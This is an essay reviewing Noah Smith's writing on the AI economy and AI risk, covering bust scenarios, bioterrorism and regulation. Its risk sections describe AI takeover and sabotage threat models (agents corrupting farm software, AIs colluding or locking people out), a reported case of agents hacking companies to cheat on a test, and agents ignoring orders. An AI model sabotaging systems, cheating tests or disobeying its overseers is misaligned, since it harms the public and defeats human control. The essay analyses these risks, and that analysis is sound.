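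He has higher hopes for AI in science. In *The Third Magic*, an essay from the end of 2022, he describes writing as the first great way people gained power over the world, because it preserved what they learned. Science was the second, because it found simple laws. AI could be the third if it can predict and control things too complicated for simple laws, even when nobody understands how it does so. The economist Brad DeLong called the essay the smartest thing he had read online that year. DeLong (2025), in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, sensibly adds that we can rely on such predictions where mistakes are local and show up quickly, but should demand a theory or rigorous trials where failure would be catastrophic.

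Faster science might not mean faster growth. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, cites the growth economist Chad Jones's point that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, antibiotics and the personal computer each transformed daily life in that time, but none raised the growth rate for long. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Smith believes, AI could help science greatly and still only keep growth at 2%.

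### Does the boom do anything for ordinary Americans?

Paul Krugman disagrees, and in a September 2026 post he called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and wrote that corporations had never spent so much to create so few jobs. He said the spending had also helped push up interest rates. He expected the money going into data centers to produce a surge in business construction, but spending on that construction had been flat under Trump. He cited research by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who found that construction makes up only about a third of a data center's cost.

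Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, answers that people interested in jobs should count jobs, not dollars. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, even though about 13% of construction workers are undocumented and the government has been deporting them. A Goldman Sachs breakdown shows the biggest gains among the kinds of workers that data centers need. Construction workers' real wages have also risen since mid-2022. Smith adds that Krugman has basically ignored the boom's fiscal, macroeconomic and consumer benefits.

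The breakdown by type of worker is the best part of this reply, because total construction employment includes people building houses, roads and chip factories, many of whom would have had work without AI. But Krugman's figures don't prove his case either. Data centers could be creating plenty of jobs while other business construction shrinks, perhaps because of the high interest rates he complains about. Electricians would then gain from the boom while others lost projects to it, and we couldn't tell from either man's totals how many jobs AI had added overall.

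Smith and Krugman agree more than this exchange suggests. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) says AI is certainly not a passing fad and that nobody knows how it will affect the economy. Krugman (2025) warned that a technology can transform society without making money for the companies that build it, which is also Smith's main worry about the investment boom.

### How a useful technology can ruin its investors

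In a December 2025 post, which DeLong reprinted with comments as *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (2025), Smith described three ways the AI boom could end badly. He dismissed the first, that AI would turn out like virtual reality. Meta spent $77 billion on its Metaverse and few people wanted it, whereas 40% of people were already using AI at work by late 2024.

He takes the railroads more seriously. In 1873 a wave of bad railroad loans caused a banking crisis and a long depression, although America hadn't built too many railroads and the network never stopped growing. The problem was that a railroad earns its full value only after new towns, industries and supply chains grow up along it. The Sears catalog, which sold goods by rail to the whole country, didn't begin to transform retailing until 1888. Banks can lend much faster than businesses can create that value, and the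 loans still come due on schedule.

AI companies could run into the same problem even if AI eventually does everything its boosters promise. A company that makes $50 billion a year and spends $40 billion on data centers can lose all of it and survive. If it spends $70 billion, it may have to take a couple of years of losses to pay off its loans. The danger is greater at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the data center operator CoreWeave, which have borrowed without having a large profitable business. If they can't repay their loans, the banks and private credit funds that lent to them may fail or stop lending, and healthy companies that need loans will suffer too.

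In Smith's remaining scenario, the AI industry is like the airlines, which provide an enormously useful service but make little money because competition keeps fares down. DeLong thinks this is the most likely outcome. He expects Google, Apple, Microsoft and the other giants to give away good-enough AI rather than let a newcomer take their existing profits, which would be very good for customers but not for investors.

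Smith's 2025 reassurance that the railroad buildout dwarfed spending on data centers already looks out of date. Railroad construction peaked at nearly 5% of GDP (Fortune, 2026), and *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports a Brookings projection that AI will take an even larger share. Smith also noted that the big technology companies had until recently paid for their AI spending with their own cash, but warned that this might not last. He says in a footnote that profit and free cash flow, the cash left after investment, tend to move together. They diverge in a building boom because a data center uses up cash immediately, while accountants spread its cost over years of profits.

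Smith returned to the comparison on October 15, 2026, in *AI vs. the railroads*. The post led to a conversation the next month, in which Smith and Azhar (2026), in *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom*, talked over the possibility of a bust but reached no firm conclusions. (Azeem Azhar writes the technology newsletter Exponential View.)

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), later published in Azhar's newsletter, reports that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, and that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Falling share prices alone wouldn't repeat 1873, which began with unpaid loans, because shareholders' losses don't necessarily bring down banks. But outside money, much of it debt, is also helping to pay for the AI buildout. On the other hand, AI already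 has paying customers, and Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. To cover the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, which gives Smith's timing problem a deadline of about two years.

### Electricity and sharing the gains

In *AI's big messaging pivot*, Smith returns to his worry that data centers could compete with people for energy. Higher power bills would offset some of the benefits he lists when arguing against Krugman, and all households would pay them, including those with no one working in construction.

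Smith agrees that ordinary Americans could get more out of the boom and likes some of the economist Jared Bernstein's ideas for spreading its benefits, but he is wary of open-ended commitments. In July 2026 a friend asked him to sign "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI's transformation of the economy that many well-known economists had endorsed. *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong, 2026) reprints Smith's refusal. He wanted to know exactly what the actions were, because people who have agreed that something must be done can end up accepting whatever somebody proposes next.

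## Why did a critic of AI doom come to fear a catastrophe, and what would he do about it?

The month after he refused to sign "We Must Act Now", Smith wrote that terrorists using AI had about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization. Three years earlier he had treated the idea that chatbots might kill everyone as a joke.

Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, listed ways that humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and killer robots, and asked how a program that only talks could cause any of them. For a chatbot to start a nuclear war, an officer with the launch codes would have to ask it whether to fire and then do what it said. A chatbot might teach terrorists to make weapons, but it would have learned the method from published sources that a determined search would also find. Smith even hoped terrorists would try, because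 chatbots made up so much that the terrorists might blow themselves up. A chatbot that talked people into destroying themselves would add one more bad influence to a world that already has cults and despots. He thought society should protect its deadliest weapons against human craziness instead of trying to slow AI down.

One reader called this a straw man. Hardly anyone in AI safety thought the chatbots of 2023 could end the world, the reader wrote, but they were a sign of how fast the field was moving. Smith had allowed that some future AI might kill us all, but he wrongly doubted that LLMs brought such an AI any closer. He quoted a scenario in which AI systems steal money and trick a lab into making a deadly germ. He replied that LLMs can't use a bank's systems "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do," and AI companies then spent three years training them to use other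 people's software.

### Why a superintelligence might leave us alone

In December 2025 Smith took on the larger fear, that superintelligence might kill us. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build it. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, grants that he can't rule this out. He compares the question to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. But he thinks the same caution would have kept us hunter-gatherers for fear of what farming might lead to.

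He expects coexistence because an AI clever enough to run the physical world should also see that cooperation is a better long-term strategy than genocide. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. He also told Shapira that a superintelligence would have very little reason to kill humans.

The comparison with people is shaky because rich countries gain a lot from trading with each other, while an AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and robots might need nothing from us. Smith himself supplies a counterexample when he likens a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, since the settlers' more advanced technology didn't make them peaceful.

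Smith says he has always expected something posthuman to replace us eventually. He hopes humans and AIs will coexist as they do in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilization and look after the people in it. Early in 2026 he described this future so gloomily that readers asked what had changed his mind. He was gloomy partly because his rabbit had been sick, and partly because he had become much more worried about AI killing people.

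### What he missed

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith says his 2023 post would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". Chatbots are only one use of LLMs, and the coding agents he failed to foresee are another. But changing that word would not fully correct the post, because he also wrote that LLMs had no plausible path to ending humanity "even if they gained autonomy".

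He now ranks three dangers, and a robot uprising worries him least in the near term. An AI could safely get rid of us only if it controlled everything needed to make more of itself, from mining to robot factories, and robotics is still too crude for that.

The second danger is that farm machinery stops working. Tractors, harvesters and food processing plants run on software, which AI will soon write. If AI sabotaged it, people would start to starve within weeks, and there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. Smith cites an Anthropic experiment in which developers learned a new programming tool with or without AI help. Those with help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just done. He ranks this danger below bioterrorism because no company has a monopoly on AI, so people could probably use another model to fix the damage. He admits this wouldn't work if the AIs colluded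 or the rogue one locked everybody out.

Smith worries most about a person who wants to destroy humanity getting an AI agent without safeguards to design deadly viruses and have a laboratory make them. This requires neither a robot army nor an AI with desires of its own. Smith also expects competition to push people out of laboratory work, as it is pushing them out of coding, which would leave fewer people able to notice such a plot.

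### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith gave Shapira a short version of his new view, in which AI goes from chatbot to genie to god. A genie is extremely capable and can work for a long time without supervision, but it has no stable goals of its own and does what people tell it. A god has a will of its own, and Smith still expects it to leave us alone. He thinks the genie is more dangerous because some of the people giving it orders will be murderous. He was surprised by how powerful an AI could become while remaining a "dutiful slave".

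He also thinks new technologies do their worst damage early. Industrial technology led to the world wars before countries learned to live with it, and the nuclear powers built about 70,000 strategic warheads before they cut their arsenals. Shapira doubted that AI would follow any of these patterns. Smith agreed that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened, but he didn't see why thought experiments about superintelligence should be a better guide than history.

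Smith finds it reassuring when AI agents misbehave. An agent that doesn't always obey might refuse a murderous order, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to treat a false alarm as an American missile attack. Small incidents also warn society before a big one. Later events in 2026 support this second reason. After a swarm of agents hacked several companies to cheat on a test, an incident known as the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei cited it in his call for the industry to slow down. The first reason is weaker, since an agent that ignores orders can ignore a safety rule just as easily. Smith himself considers the second most likely route to doom to be an agent that misunderstands an instruction and causes the catastrophe by accident.

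In December 2025 Smith had put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The 10% he gave Shapira a few months later is mainly the risk that civilization collapses and the survivors might never rebuild it. He guessed that he would earlier have put that risk at about 1%, so this is the tenfold increase in the title of Shapira's episode. The increase comes from the genie, as his estimate for the god has barely changed.

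He reached 10% partly by arguing with AI models. Their estimates started at 1.5%, and he "badgered" them with more considerations until they reached 10%, where they stuck. That is poor evidence, because he pushed in only one direction. If he had spent as long telling the models why viruses are hard to make, their estimates might have ended up below 1.5%. He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that we had "better act as if the ten percenters are right." This may be a sensible way to choose a policy, but it doesn't show which group is right.

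### The quarrel over how to scare people

Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for seeing in 2023 that AI was heading toward agents. Smith said he thought less of Yudkowsky than before, and that Yudkowsky's work had "massively raised P(Doom)" by making it harder to warn officials.

Smith argues that people don't act on dangers they have never seen, the same point he makes about the labs' sales pitch. He concludes that the more clearly someone explains the danger of superintelligence, the less likely officials are to act, even if Yudkowsky is right. He told Shapira to decide which policy he wanted and then work out what would persuade officials to adopt it. Smith would start with AI bioterrorism, because an official who can't take that seriously will never worry about superintelligence.

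Shapira puts his p(doom) at about 50% and doesn't expect survivors. He conceded that Smith might be right about some policy discussions, and that Yudkowsky's emphasis would be a shame if human misuse were the main danger. But he believes superintelligence is the main danger, and he didn't see how good policy could come from people whose estimates were far too low. He also found it strange to get passionate advice on reaching his goals from someone so much less worried. Smith answered that a 10% risk already justifies drastic action, so for now they want policy to move in the same direction. He admitted he didn't know whether that should mean pausing AI development or something else.

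A difficult case for Smith's theory of persuasion soon followed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within about two days. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Barack Obama then urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of 20 years.

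Coxon had given the kind of warning that Smith said couldn't work. Smith isn't sure why it spread when similar resignations hadn't, but one of his guesses is the Hugging Face attack, which would fit his view that people need to see a small disaster first. Speeches and draft bills aren't laws, but after September it is hard to argue that talk of superintelligence only puts politicians off.

### Could anyone make a doomsday virus?

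In *Here’s how we’re all going to die* (August 28, 2026), Smith attributes the 10% risk of collapse to AI-enabled bioterrorism alone, and estimates a roughly 30% risk of "truly world-changing levels of destruction" from it. He says both numbers are off the top of his head, and he gives no time frame for either. He remains fairly calm about most other AI risks, but thinks this one is more catastrophic than climate change and will arrive sooner.

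The reply he hears most often is that AI will also make vaccines. Smith thinks AI might design one within hours, but the virus would already be spreading, and distributing the Covid vaccines took months even after we knew how to make them.

Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length a scathing answer from the biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer. Wilke accepts that somebody might one day use an AI-designed germ to kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is at least a few decades away. His main reason is that viruses generally face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. Ordinary flu spreads easily, while H5N1 bird flu is much deadlier but has never caused a pandemic in people. Nobody has done the basic science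 needed to get around this trade-off, and Wilke says an AI couldn't work it out without long and expensive experiments. He thinks Covid was close to the worst a pandemic virus can do, because it killed many millions while staying mild enough in most people that they kept spreading it.

The point about experiments is stronger than the one about Covid. Smallpox was contagious and very deadly, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone. They had no immunity and no modern medicine, but their deaths show that natural viruses can be worse than Covid. In their December conversation, Smith and Naam add that natural viruses kill by accident, so they may not show what someone could make on purpose.

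Smith answers skeptical biologists by arguing that experts keep underestimating AI. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it within weeks. But testing a virus requires a laboratory, while checking a proof doesn't, and Smith concedes that biology isn't math. His better argument is that society will take years to build its defenses, so it should prepare for what AI will be able to do when they are finished, even if Wilke is right about today's AI.

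Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering at MIT, sides with Smith. In a September post that Smith and Naam quote, he asks colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He says most designs for such a weapon would fail, but enough attempts would still be a serious problem. He also points out that a careful scientist who did see a way to build one would keep quiet. This makes the argument hard to test, because experts would be just as quiet if there were no way to build one.

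The virologist Jason Kaelber falls in between. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. So some people are trying, although their requests don't show that they could have succeeded. Kaelber and Wiley (2026) write in *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* that the danger is real but isn't the civilization-ending threat that some imagine. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes new viruses that scientists have already created with AI, but these infect only bacteria and are more than 90% similar to existing ones, far from what Smith fears.

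The evidence on how much AI helps people in a laboratory is better, but mixed. On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Surveyed experts had expected AI to match a top team of virologists in 2030, but it did so by April 2025. Transformer also reports a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with an LLM from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks. The LLM made no significant difference, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful source.

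The trial is the more direct evidence about novices, and it counts against the idea that a chatbot can turn an angry teenager into a virologist. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and so few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test Smith's scenario, in which an agent finds a lab to do the work for the teenager. That scenario depends on whether labs check what they are making and for whom. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled researcher with AI help, than about novices.

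### From a light touch to weapons control

Smith used to be skeptical of safety rules. In 2024, in *How I would regulate AI*, he praised the Biden administration for its light touch, which mainly meant requiring safety tests on the most capable models. He doubted that California's proposed SB 1047 would work because it would have required companies to know what a model could do before they trained it, which he thought was impossible. He expected them to respond with "B.S. claims" of safety that nobody could verify. He also thought companies were already trying hard to limit the risks.

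Smith sounds quite different in his 2026 essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, which starts from a fight between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic objected to uses of its AI such as mass surveillance. The Trump administration stopped working with the company and labeled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with firms such as Nvidia and Google. Smith dislikes the administration's methods and is friends with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, but he sides with the government on the main question. He argues that a state has to be stronger than anyone inside it. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, he thinks a company that keeps full control of it is like a private owner of nuclear weapons, which no government will tolerate.

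This is more convincing as a prediction than as advice. Smith says any state, democratic or not, would try to take control, and he recommends that Anthropic submit. He says less about what a government might do with such a weapon, although that was the company's worry.

He then turns to the AI agents that anyone can use. Americans can own guns but not working tanks, and Smith expects agents to become more dangerous than either. The best argument for not regulating them is the one for cars, which can also kill a crowd but are essential to the economy. He suspects the real reason nobody regulates agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one in a major attack. A commenter pointed out that hobbyists' model airplanes had led to the drones that now blow up oil refineries. Smith replied that governments restricted drones early, though probably because they were a nuisance and invaded privacy.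 He wrote that people might support rules for agents if they heard that agents could hack their home cameras.

He complains that the public has these tools without licensing, monitoring or central control, but he doesn't say which of the three he wants. He turned down "We Must Act Now" because it didn't specify which actions to take, but his own post doesn't either.

Even so, his views have changed a lot. In 2023 he argued against slowing AI, and in December 2025 he compared jailing people who try to build superintelligence to the work of the "Turing Cops" in the novel *Neuromancer*. He now accepts state control of the most powerful AI, regulating AI agents like weapons and, for economic reasons, some limit on data centers.

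But American rules alone wouldn't be enough. The teenager in his August scenario uses a Chinese model that has had its safeguards removed and isn't among the best. That helps explain why Smith wrote in the subtitle of his September post that we need to make both skeptics and China "properly scared". Amodei had just called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had quickly agreed, but a slowdown among American labs wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

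Smith is more specific about biology. He and Naam call for vaccines, early detection of new pathogens and cleaner indoor air. They also call for efforts to stop people from making bioweapons, because "our bodies will never be fortresses." Wilke thinks the doomsday virus is a fantasy, but he also wants better surveillance, faster vaccines and cleaner air. Another obvious step is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. No US law required this in early 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would.
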